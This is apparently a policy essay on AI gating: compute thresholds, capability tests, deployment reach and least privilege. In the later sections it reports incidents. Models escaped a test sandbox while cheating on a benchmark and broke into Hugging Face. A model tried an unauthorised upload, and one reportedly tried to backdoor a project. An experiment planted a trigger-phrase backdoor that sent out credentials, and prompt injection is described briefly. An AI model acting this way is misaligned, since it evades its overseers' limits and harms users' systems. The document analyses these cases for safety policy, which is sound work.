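| Expanding a trained model into a larger one | 20% to 76% less training compute | Yes, including the original model's training |
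| More computing at run time | About 100 times less training compute, in exchange for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | No |

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses models as capable as those it once caught. Meanwhile, spending on training is growing, and more models cross the threshold. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market that was officially above 10²⁵ FLOP and a handful that probably were. By the end of that year, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

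The threshold is hard to change because rising efficiency and rising spending call for opposite corrections. Lowering it as efficiency improves would keep catching the same capabilities but reach more start-ups and academics every year. Raising it with spending would keep it on the frontier, but capabilities that were recently at the frontier would go untested. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to help their own companies. The Commission then made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission had not committed to an update.

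Heim and Koessler propose reviewing the compute threshold every few months. They also mention a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. An automatic threshold would work well for spotting new dangers but badly for tracking old ones, because it would rise each year while the compute needed for any given capability fell.

Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, which takes relatively little training but a lot of computing at run time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined this in an article with policy writers from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute, though OpenAI has not confirmed either point. DeepSeek's R1-Zero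 improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reasoning training that took a fifth as much compute as training the base model.

These results weaken Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only the compute used in pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. They recommended this partly because later training usually added around 1% more compute, and at most about 14%, in the language models they knew of. The EU and California also count later training, which now looks like the better choice. But even a full count gives an hour of reasoning training the same weight as an hour of pre-training, although the reasoning training may add far more ability.

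Run-time computing helps small models less than the table suggests. At the rate that Pistillo and Villalobos give, making the laptop model perform like one with 100 times its training compute would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing per answer. A one-minute answer would then take between two and seventeen hours on the same laptop. A patient attacker might accept that for a few important questions, or rent faster hardware.

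Distillation is the most serious loophole for small models because developers often make them this way. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute.

Under the EU's guidelines for the upper threshold, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, to within 30%. This total excludes compute used to train the teacher model and any reward models (models that score answers during reinforcement learning). It includes compute used to generate the teacher's text for the student, even for samples the developer discards, unless the text is publicly available.

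Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, writes a trillion tokens of private training text for the laptop model. Training the teacher took about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Writing the text takes about a third as much computing per token as training does, so the bill is

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The laptop model's total rises from 8.6 × 10²³ to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher's training adds nothing to this total, even though it took about fifty times as much compute as the student's. If the developer published the text, the compute used to generate it wouldn't count either.

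Pistillo and Villalobos would have regulators multiply the training compute of distilled models by up to ten, to account for the compute that distillation saves. At a factor of ten, the laptop model would count as 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's upper threshold, and a distilled model with 30 billion parameters trained on the same amount of data would count as 6.5 × 10²⁵, well over it. The correction is crude because a model distilled from a weak teacher gains much less than one distilled from a strong teacher.

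Defenders of thresholds reply that none of this changes which models are most capable. Heim and Koessler expect a model to gain from later improvements without advancing by several generations, and some improvements work better on larger models. Epoch AI also expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most compute. This is probably right, and it is enough for thresholds to work as a filter for new dangers. But a model's danger depends on its own capabilities, so a small model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if a larger one could help more.

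### When the capability moves down

If dangers appear first in large models, small models need less gating as long as the large ones have no dangerous abilities. When developers have tested the most capable models for a dangerous ability and not found it, models trained with far less compute are unlikely to have it. The main exceptions are specialised models, such as those trained on biological data, which typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models.

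Once a frontier model does show the ability, its test result no longer clears the models below it. How long the small ones stay safe then depends on how quickly the compute needed for that ability falls. If the ability first appears at C₀ FLOP, and the requirement shrinks by a factor r each year, models trained with C FLOP can have it after

t = log(C₀ / C) / log r years.

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year (r = 3, chosen purely as an illustration) and the ability first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP. Models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then have it after 2.1 years, and successors to the laptop model, trained with the same 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, could have it after 4.3 years. A tenfold saving from distillation would shorten the laptop model's lag to 2.2 years.

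Transformer's proposal would raise the threshold if the tests find nothing, but it doesn't specify what should happen to smaller models after a positive result. Transformer concedes in a closing note that dangerous capabilities will probably "trickle down" to them. Heim and Koessler go further, arguing that a threshold might need to fall at most as fast as the compute required for a given capability, because better defences could make that capability less dangerous in the meantime. Large models probably now give cause for concern about weapons. By October 2025, Anthropic was running its larger models behind filters against help with biological and chemical weapons.

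A defender of lighter gating could accept all this and add a condition. Small models would stay exempt until tests found a particular danger in a frontier model. Developers of small models would then run a short test for that danger alone, starting with models distilled from a teacher model that had it. Most small developers would still have little to do.

Lowering the threshold later works better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. Heim and Koessler estimate that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times the original compute, and people who download a model can keep making them for years. At the top of that range, such improvements could bring the laptop model up to the level of one trained with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a regulator lowers the threshold then, it will be too late for the copies already downloaded.

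## The case for the same gating at the same capability

Supporters of equal gating hold that a model's size doesn't matter once it has a dangerous capability. If two models give an attacker the same help with a pathogen or a break-in, they should pass the same gate, whether training cost $70 million or $600,000.

The argument is that a model needs safeguards because of what it helps people do, whatever its size. Suppose a developer delays releasing its frontier model until it has added safeguards, because the model can guide a novice through a step in growing a virus at which novices usually fail. If the 4-billion-parameter laptop model gives the same help, the same reason for delay applies. Exempting it would also undo much of the good of delaying the frontier model, because the novice could just use the small one.

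A small model with open weights may be easier to misuse than a larger one with the same ability. An attacker who runs it on a laptop doesn't have to rent hardware, so no cloud company has a record of the work. This doesn't apply to a small hosted model, because its developer can monitor users as closely as the developer of a large one can.

"The same help" has to mean the help an attacker could get after some effort, including fine-tuning, tools and long reasoning. The same gate means the same standard of safety, which developers may have to meet in different ways. A company that hosts its model can filter answers and block abusers, but a company that wants to publish weights has to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. The same standard is therefore harder to meet for open-weight models of every size.

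Some supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends compute only as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that whether a risky activity goes ahead should be decided using capability thresholds and thresholds based on estimated risk, not compute thresholds. The two camps therefore disagree mostly about models below the compute threshold, which nobody has to test.

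### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

The best-known political statement of the argument came from Governor Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill, by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Wiener's office, lists the harms he had in mind: automated crime, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons.

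According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The cost condition probably raised the effective threshold above 10²⁶ operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, a $100 million training run would have used about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

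The bill also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, cost more than $10 million. A 4-billion-parameter model distilled from a covered model would have met neither definition.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) described the central question as whether to regulate models by the cost and computation behind them or by their actual risks. He warned that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", and that "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

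He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions. Equal gating would not address that objection, because a highly capable model would face the same gate even if most customers used it to draft emails.

Critics replied that Newsom's point about smaller models was a reason to add them to the bill, not to drop the large ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought it obvious that a lower threshold would not have made Newsom more likely to sign. Weeks earlier, Newsom had warned about the bill's "chilling effect". Mowshowitz quotes Michael Cohen, who pointed out that legislators could have started with rules for bigger models and extended them later. He also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who didn't believe Newsom's explanation either but saw a sound case for separate rules for the most expensive models, partly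 because such rules keep the market easy for start-ups to enter.

The critics' argument is stronger. If a large and a small model are equally dangerous, a law that covers one of them protects people better than no law. The law could make people less safe by giving them a false sense of security only if they took fewer precautions because of it, and Newsom gave no evidence that they would. A year later he signed SB 53, which has much lighter duties but also leaves out small models, so it is hard to believe that the gap in coverage decided the veto, though his claim about small models may still be true.

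### Hooker's critique of compute

Two months before the veto, Sara Hooker (2024) had made the technical case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She concluded that compute thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker was the head of Cohere For AI, part of a company that develops language models, according to *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's policy primer based on her essay.

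Her first reason is that the same amount of compute can produce models of very different ability. Cleaner data, distillation and better training methods all let a developer train a more capable model with less compute. On one public leaderboard, the best models with up to 13 billion parameters (her cut-off for "small") roughly doubled their average score in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outscored the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence against a FLOP threshold than they seem, because the scores measure general ability and parameter count is not training compute.

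Her second reason is that a count of training operations leaves out what happens after training. A user can put entire books into a model's prompt, or connect the model to a database it searches before answering, and either could supply sensitive biological data that was never in its training set. The count also treats a model with safety training and one without it as equally risky.

Hooker then questions whether anyone knows where to put the threshold. Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well, but regulators need to know when particular abilities will appear. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved smoothly and predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. Others improve erratically, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 models. She found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over another number.

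She used the lower biological threshold in President Biden's executive order as a test case. xTrimoPGLM, a biological model, exceeded it by a factor of six but did not appear much more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Llama-molinst-protein-7b, a small model that can work with protein sequences, probably fell outside the biological category because most of its training data was not biological. The threshold could therefore cover harmless models and miss relevant ones.

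*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats this critique and adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. *Small models, big threats* (2026) urges policymakers to consider capability, intent and potential harm alongside compute. Hooker's complaint in July 2024 that the thresholds applied to almost no deployed models is now out of date, because tens of models were heading past 10²⁵ by this spring.

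Her point about unpredictability weakens the case for exempting models below the compute threshold. A regulator who can't predict when a dangerous ability will appear can't be sure that a model just below the threshold lacks it. Compute can still serve as a first filter, because new abilities may appear first in the largest models.

### Small, hidden and modified models

Edward Kembery's Cambridge master's thesis, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), extends the argument from single thresholds to the whole approach to governing AI, which he calls "Big Compute". He says this approach assumes that dangerous models will come from a few well-known companies with huge data centres. He expects five developments to undermine it: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised computing and open weights. He sets no parameter count for "small" models, but describes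 them as below the compute thresholds and cheap enough for many more people to build and run.

In his scheme, a model can escape a regulator's notice by being below the threshold and legally exempt, above it but unreported, or outside the regulator's jurisdiction. A capability threshold solves only the first problem, because a developer who conceals a large training run will not volunteer the model for testing, and a foreign developer can publish weights that people everywhere will download.

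Augmented models are also a problem for capability tests. Kembery uses the term "capability keys" for prompting methods, fine-tuned weights and similar additions that circulate online and make existing models more capable. A small open-weight model might pass a test in January and fail it in December because someone has published a better way to use it. The developer of a hosted model can test it again and add safeguards, but retesting an open-weight model only gives people information about copies they already have.

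Kembery had little evidence on decentralised computing. The marketplace he describes offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, when a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. He also acknowledges that closing these gaps would be difficult, because evaluations are expensive to run, hard to check, and hardest on small teams. His own proposals focus on access, information security and oversight of decentralised computing, so he agrees with supporters of equal gating more about the problem than about the solution.

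### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, the debate turned to open models that were not necessarily small. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was considering action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese labs it suspected of distilling American models.

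Twenty-five companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix more faults in a model they can inspect. Microsoft's online copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI.

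Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website three days after the letter (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He supported export controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. He also proposed mandatory testing before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks, of all "sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

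This is almost pure equal gating, except that Amodei gives no cut-off, such as a benchmark score, number of FLOP or parameter count, for when a model becomes "sufficiently capable". He welcomes industry proposals that would test the most capable models and entirely exempt less capable ones, "such as those from startups and academia". He would gate models by capability, but his examples of exempt models describe who made them. A start-up can distil a very capable small model, and he does not say whether it would have to be tested or how anyone would know.

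The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. The signatories support benchmarking and red teaming, Amodei opposes a ban, and both prefer targeted rules on distillation to sweeping ones. They disagree about what evidence should come before a restriction. Taken literally, "demonstrated harms" means waiting until someone has misused a model, by which time nobody can withdraw open weights. Amodei would accept a test result as enough. He is especially worried about biology, where he thinks an attacker might act quickly while defenders need years to develop and distribute a vaccine. The signatories can reply that a test may exaggerate the danger and that a company can't recover a year lost to an unnecessary restriction.

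Both sides stand to profit from their positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and are preparing to go public. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American labs from competition but said that this was never his goal. A testing requirement would also suit Anthropic, which already runs such tests. But business interest doesn't predict every signature, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they mostly sell closed models.

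Both sides could cite events from that month. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, which supports the signatories' point that closed models aren't inherently safe. Axios also reports that closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs for security reasons, so Hugging Face used open models it could run itself. But the incident showed what very capable models can do without permission, which is Amodei's reason for testing them. No small model was involved, and neither document discusses size as a safety question.

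A neutral rule could still affect open-weight developers more. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and cede leadership in open models to other countries. If a capable model fails the test, a company with a hosted version can add monitoring and release it anyway, but an open-weight developer may have to retrain it. Supporters of equal gating would say this extra burden reflects a real difference in risk.

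### Finding the capable models without testing everything

Equal gating is harder to apply than a compute threshold, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but someone has to test a model to learn what it can do. Requiring tests of every model would burden every university and hobbyist who publishes one, but exempting models that developers consider too weak to matter would make the rule depend on their guesses.

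One answer is to use training compute to choose which models to test, as suggested by Pistillo and Villalobos and by *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Even this list keeps growing, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. For small models, this answer also abandons the principle of the same gating at the same capability, because a filter at 10²⁵ FLOP would never select the laptop model.

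A short screening test keeps the principle and costs much less than a full assessment. Suppose N developers each publish one model, a screen costs s, a full assessment costs F, and the screen sends a share q of the models on to the full assessment. The total cost is

N × (s + qF).

In an example with invented numbers, 5 of 1,000 small models are dangerous, a screen costs $2,000 per model, and a full assessment costs $200,000. If the screen catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it flags about 104. Screening every model and fully assessing the flagged ones costs $22.8 million, compared with $200 million for fully assessing all 1,000. If developers publish 1,000 models a year, the screen misses an average of one dangerous model every two years.

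Computing time would be a tiny part of the cost of an assessment. Having the laptop model answer 2,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a fifty-millionth of its training compute. The expensive parts are expert time, experiments with human users and serious attempts to bring out hidden abilities. The signatories of the July letter asked the government to invest in shared evaluation tools, which could lower the cost to small developers of the screening that Amodei's proposal requires.

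Hooker has the most developed proposal for choosing which models to audit. She would rank models on an index of several measures, including specialised benchmarks for the risks that worry regulators and possibly compute, and audit the top 5% to 10% each year. Regulators would know roughly how many audits to expect, and they could compare biological models with each other instead of with chatbots.

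However, a percentile rule doesn't apply the same gate to the same capability. If the whole field improves, a small model could match the dangerous ability of last year's top model and still rank too low for an audit. If no model were dangerous, auditors would still have to audit the top-ranked ones. A fixed threshold on a test for one danger would fit the principle better, and Hooker's specialised benchmarks could serve as the test. Regulators would then have to update it as developers learned to train for it.

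Developers can also save money by relying on a stronger related model's test results. The EU's Code of Practice already lets providers do this under limited conditions, and Google uses tests of its stronger models to help assess weaker ones. If testers have fine-tuned a teacher model for a dangerous task and it still fails, a general-purpose student distilled from it will very probably fail too. One full assessment could then clear a family of small models. A university that lightly adapts a published model could also cite the original developer's tests, as long as its own training data is unrelated to the danger.

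The method works only when the stronger model passes its tests. If it fails, the student model needs its own test. A specialised model may also outperform a larger related model at the one task it was built for, which was Newsom's worry.

Regulators can also keep the power to cover models below the compute threshold in exceptional cases, as the EU does. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that this power could apply to a distilled model that stays under 10²⁵ FLOP. The power places no burden on most small developers, but someone has to notice the model first.

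A defender of lighter gating could accept a conditional exemption, under which small models take a short test once a frontier model has shown a particular danger. Equal gating comes close to this if screening takes few resources. The two positions still differ on specialised small models, which could be dangerous before any frontier model shows the same danger. It is reasonable to screen those from the start and let ordinary small models wait, because a general-purpose model trained with little compute is unlikely to be the first to have a dangerous ability. For open-weight models, the screen should include a few minutes of harmful fine-tuning, since an attacker can do the same after downloading the file.

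## The case for judging users reached and tools connected

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but the harm it does also depends on how many people use it and what they connect it to. Supporters of deployment-based conditions would therefore base a model's release safeguards on its reach and tool access. They argue that a weak model that can run code, send email and spend money for millions of users may do more harm than a strong one that only answers questions.

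An answer does no damage until someone acts on it, and that person has a chance to notice a mistake. An agent can act without that check. Its expected damage per day is roughly

N × a × p × L,

where N is the number of users, a is the number of actions it takes for each user per day, p is the chance that an action does damage before anyone stops it, and L is the average loss when that happens.

In an invented example, a start-up builds a shopping and email assistant on the 4-billion-parameter laptop model and gains 2 million users. The assistant takes 10 actions a day for each user, and one action in a million causes damage, with an average loss of $5,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a day. A frontier model without tools causes no such losses unless a person follows its advice.

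Low capability isn't very reassuring here, because a weaker model probably makes more mistakes, which raises p. But the formula is a poor guide to rare catastrophes, because one person with a dangerous enough model could cause enormous damage, and the number of other users wouldn't help predict it.

### The California report's four kinds of threshold

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) answered in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argue that duties should match the risk and not be so heavy that organisations lack the resources to comply. They describe four kinds of threshold for deciding who has which duties.

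| Kind | Possible measure for AI | Example from another field | When the developer knows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US firms with 10 or fewer employees are partly exempt from keeping injury logs | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute | Some US factories need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
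| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's strictest platform rules start at 45 million monthly users | After deployment |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of threshold that fits the rule's purpose. A rule that protects start-ups could use headcount or revenue, a rule against misuse could use test results, and a rule against large-scale disruption could use impact. They caution against ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model, while a headcount threshold could catch a large firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

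Bommasani and colleagues also advise against using training compute alone. They cite better algorithms, distillation and the shift to computing at run time, as other critics do. They add that models for different media, such as text and video, take vastly different amounts of compute, and that compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how a model spreads and how people use it. The laptop model, for example, takes the same compute to train whether it ends up with ten users or ten million. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute at most as an easy first filter.

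Bommasani and colleagues call both test results and observed impact promising for safety rules, so their report supports the same safeguards for small and frontier models about as much as it supports judging models by reach. Impact is harder to measure, because the developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it. A rule can also fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that left this decision to companies, few of which concluded that they had to do anything.

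### A small model that screens asylum claims

The number of users can also be a bad measure of how many people a model affects. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, van der Geest (2025) imagines a government that screens asylum applications with a relatively small language model. The model needs little computing power, but a biased or unexplained decision could deny someone protection or keep a family apart.

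Suppose the agency handles 50,000 applications a year and the model wrongly recommends refusal in 3% of them. If officials follow every recommendation, they wrongly refuse 1,500 people a year. If they catch half the mistakes, the number falls to 750. A count of business users, like the one in the EU's criteria, would record a single customer. Bommasani and colleagues write that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, and give employment, housing and criminal justice as examples.

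The asylum case is hypothetical, but van der Geest, of the human-rights organisation ARTICLE 19, describes a real one. The Dutch tax agency looked for benefits fraud with a simple risk-profiling algorithm that used traits such as dual nationality and income. The system discriminated against minorities and low-income families. Officials collected debts people did not owe, families were separated, and some of those wrongly flagged killed themselves.

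The damage came from the authority the agency gave this algorithm's output. The algorithm was not a language model, and no safeguard on the release of general-purpose models would have caught it. The case therefore supports rules for the agency more than release safeguards for a developer. Van der Geest similarly recommends specific requirements for sensitive fields such as health care, assessments of the real effects on people, and treating compute as only one input among many.

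### Permissions, credentials, time and copies

An agent's permissions determine which mistakes it can make. An assistant that can only read a mailbox may summarise a message badly, but one that can also send email can forward the whole mailbox to a stranger.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent into other systems. An agent that runs under an employee's account has all of that employee's access, including to systems unrelated to its task. Anyone who takes control of the agent gets the same access.

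An attacker can sometimes do this without touching the model, by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. A small model could be more exposed to such attacks than a large one if it is worse at telling its owner's instructions from planted ones. It could be less exposed if it is not capable enough to carry out a complicated plan, though some attacks may only require it to forward a message, which takes little skill.

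Unattended running time turns small risks into large ones. If each action has the same chance p of going wrong, the chance that at least one of n actions goes wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of failure, a five-action errand has a 0.05% chance of failure. Agents can now run for far longer than that. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), Anthropic's frontier model spent 34 hours on the attempt. At one action a minute, an agent would take 2,040 actions in that time and have about an 18% chance of at least one failure. A small model may lose track of such a long job sooner, which limits the deliberate harm it can do but not the accidents it causes before then.

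Copies of one model also share its faults. Suppose a million businesses each use an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 businesses have one each year. If the whole risk comes from a single fault in a model they all use, the average number of failures per year is the same, but most years have none. When the fault appears, it affects all million businesses at once, a thousand times as many as in a typical year of independent failures.

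### A backdoored 7-billion-parameter model

On 6 October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, an experiment on what a small model can do with a coding tool's access. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a small, partly tampered set of examples so that a chosen phrase would trigger hidden behaviour. They then connected it to Codex CLI, an OpenAI tool that lets a model read files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

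The model responded correctly to all 50 test requests without the phrase and called for the attacker's code in all 50 requests with it. In the full demonstration, it also sent the project's credentials to a server the researchers controlled. The experiment cost under $50. With 50 successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 94%, which would still be high enough for an attacker.

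Most of the damage came from the tool, because without permission to run commands, the same model could only have shown the programmer a command. The model's small size does not seem to be the cause, since ProjectDiscovery cites an Anthropic finding that the number of tampered examples an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models grow. ProjectDiscovery's own results fit that finding only loosely. It used about eight times as many tampered examples for the 7-billion-parameter model as the smallest number that worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the larger model also had a harder task.

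The experiment can't show how common such backdoors are, because the researchers chose the model, the phrase and the victim. It does show a limit of release gating, since the backdoor was in a modified copy and Alibaba could have run every test on the original without finding it.

Microsoft and Nvidia cover this kind of tampering in their joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models of any size. Scovetta (2026), a security manager at Microsoft, announced the guidance on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. It sorts 30 types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias. According to Help Net Security, it warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without making it less useful, so a company that tests only for usefulness would not notice.

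The two companies advise checking where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can show that a file is identical to the one the developer published, and a company should record an unsigned model as an open risk. Checking the signature would expose a tampered copy of Qwen passed off as the original. It would help much less if the company had deliberately chosen a stranger's modified version.

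The guidance also states the deployment view: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". It also depends on how the model is used and the safeguards around it. Both companies profit when businesses run open-weight models, but the ProjectDiscovery experiment supports this claim.

### Least privilege

The safeguard that best fits this view is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Microsoft's security benchmark for AI lists least privilege for agents as one control and human oversight as another. For the shopping and email assistant, they could mean:

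- permission to read orders and draft replies, but not to send them;
- its own credentials, which expire when the task ends, instead of the user's password;
- connections only to approved addresses;
- a spending limit, with a person's approval for anything above it;
- a maximum running time.

If such limits kept the average loss to $100, the assistant's expected damage would fall from $100,000 a day to $2,000. Making the model fifty times as reliable would have the same effect but be much harder. The spending limit also works whether the agent made a mistake, followed a planted instruction or had a backdoor.

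A case that the AI company Cohere published in October 2026 shows why that is useful. Wes (2026) describes it in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was asked to write a detection rule. The model ruled out using tools in its visible reasoning, but then tried to upload a test string to an address on Alibaba's cloud. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, blocked the connection.

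Many people suspected a backdoor. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) replayed the moment 64 times, and according to Wes, the upload's destination varied. He considers the backdoor unproven. The sandbox stopped the upload before anyone had settled the question, and it would have done the same for a model of any size.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a harder test of whether access or capability explains the damage. OpenAI traced it to two of its own models, which were running in an internal test with lowered safety requirements, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. Axios reports that the models were trying to cheat on a benchmark and exploited a previously unknown flaw. The number of users played no part. Access explains some of the damage, since a tighter sandbox might have contained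 the models, but they were also skilled enough to get past the boundary OpenAI had set. The 4-billion-parameter laptop model would very probably not have escaped. Least privilege is therefore most dependable for weak models, and a highly capable model needs capability gates as well.

### Unknown users, unknown tools and no recall

Opponents object that a developer has to decide on a release before anyone knows how many people the model will reach or what tools it will be connected to. Suppose the developer publishes the laptop model's weights in January, and a few hundred hobbyists use it to summarise their notes. In September the start-up launches its assistant and quickly gains 2 million users. A rule based on reach and tools would have required almost nothing in January. By September the case for safeguards is strong, but the developer can't add them to the start-up's copy, watch how the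 assistant behaves or take away its access to payments. If the start-up had used a hosted model, the developer could have required further tests before allowing payments.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that it is difficult to expect developers to follow rules about training data if they learn only after deployment that the rules apply. This is especially a problem for open-weight models, because filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that can still work after someone downloads the model. A threshold based on users reached would require that filtering months after training had ended.

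The developer can't correct a bad forecast once the weights are public, either. The UK AI Security Institute warns that open-weight models can allow harmful capabilities to spread "rapidly and irreversibly". In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (September 2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported that Hugging Face already hosted thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the refusals deliberately removed. They object that the decision to publish rests solely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standard. If that judgement depends on a guess about future users, other people bear the consequences when the guess is wrong.

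A host can also learn from misuse in a way that the publisher of weights cannot. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees.

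The objection doesn't apply to a small hosted model, whose developer can tighten the conditions as the model spreads.

### Duties for deployers and platforms

Supporters reply that the organisation deploying the model does know its users and tools. The start-up can count its 2 million customers, and it chose to connect the payments. A rule could apply to the start-up instead of the developer. For instance, a company whose product spends money might have to show, before passing a certain number of users, that it limits the agent's access and has tested the exact copy it runs. Such a test could find a backdoor added after the original release, although the ProjectDiscovery model would have passed any test that didn't include the secret phrase.

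Existing frameworks divide the work this way. Under Google's guidance on secure AI, model creators are responsible for cleaning training data, and both they and the companies that use their models are responsible for protecting user data. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation says that the business deploying a system must make sure it is secure.

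Companies also have a financial reason to do this. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that a business hosting its own open-weight model may have no supplier to cover its losses if the output is harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. It recommends human review, documentation and technical safeguards.

Platforms can enforce limits that a deployer forgets to set. A cloud provider or the maker of a coding tool can restrict an agent from outside the model, so the model's faults matter less. IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) describes Nvidia's OpenShell, which sets boundaries for agents built on open or closed models. It also describes a separate monitor that Nvidia says can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross those boundaries.

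Testing a downloaded copy is also becoming easier. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, a public set of tools developed with Microsoft and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. It includes evaluations, shared definitions of risk, and further training to correct weaknesses. A start-up could use it instead of building its own test programme.

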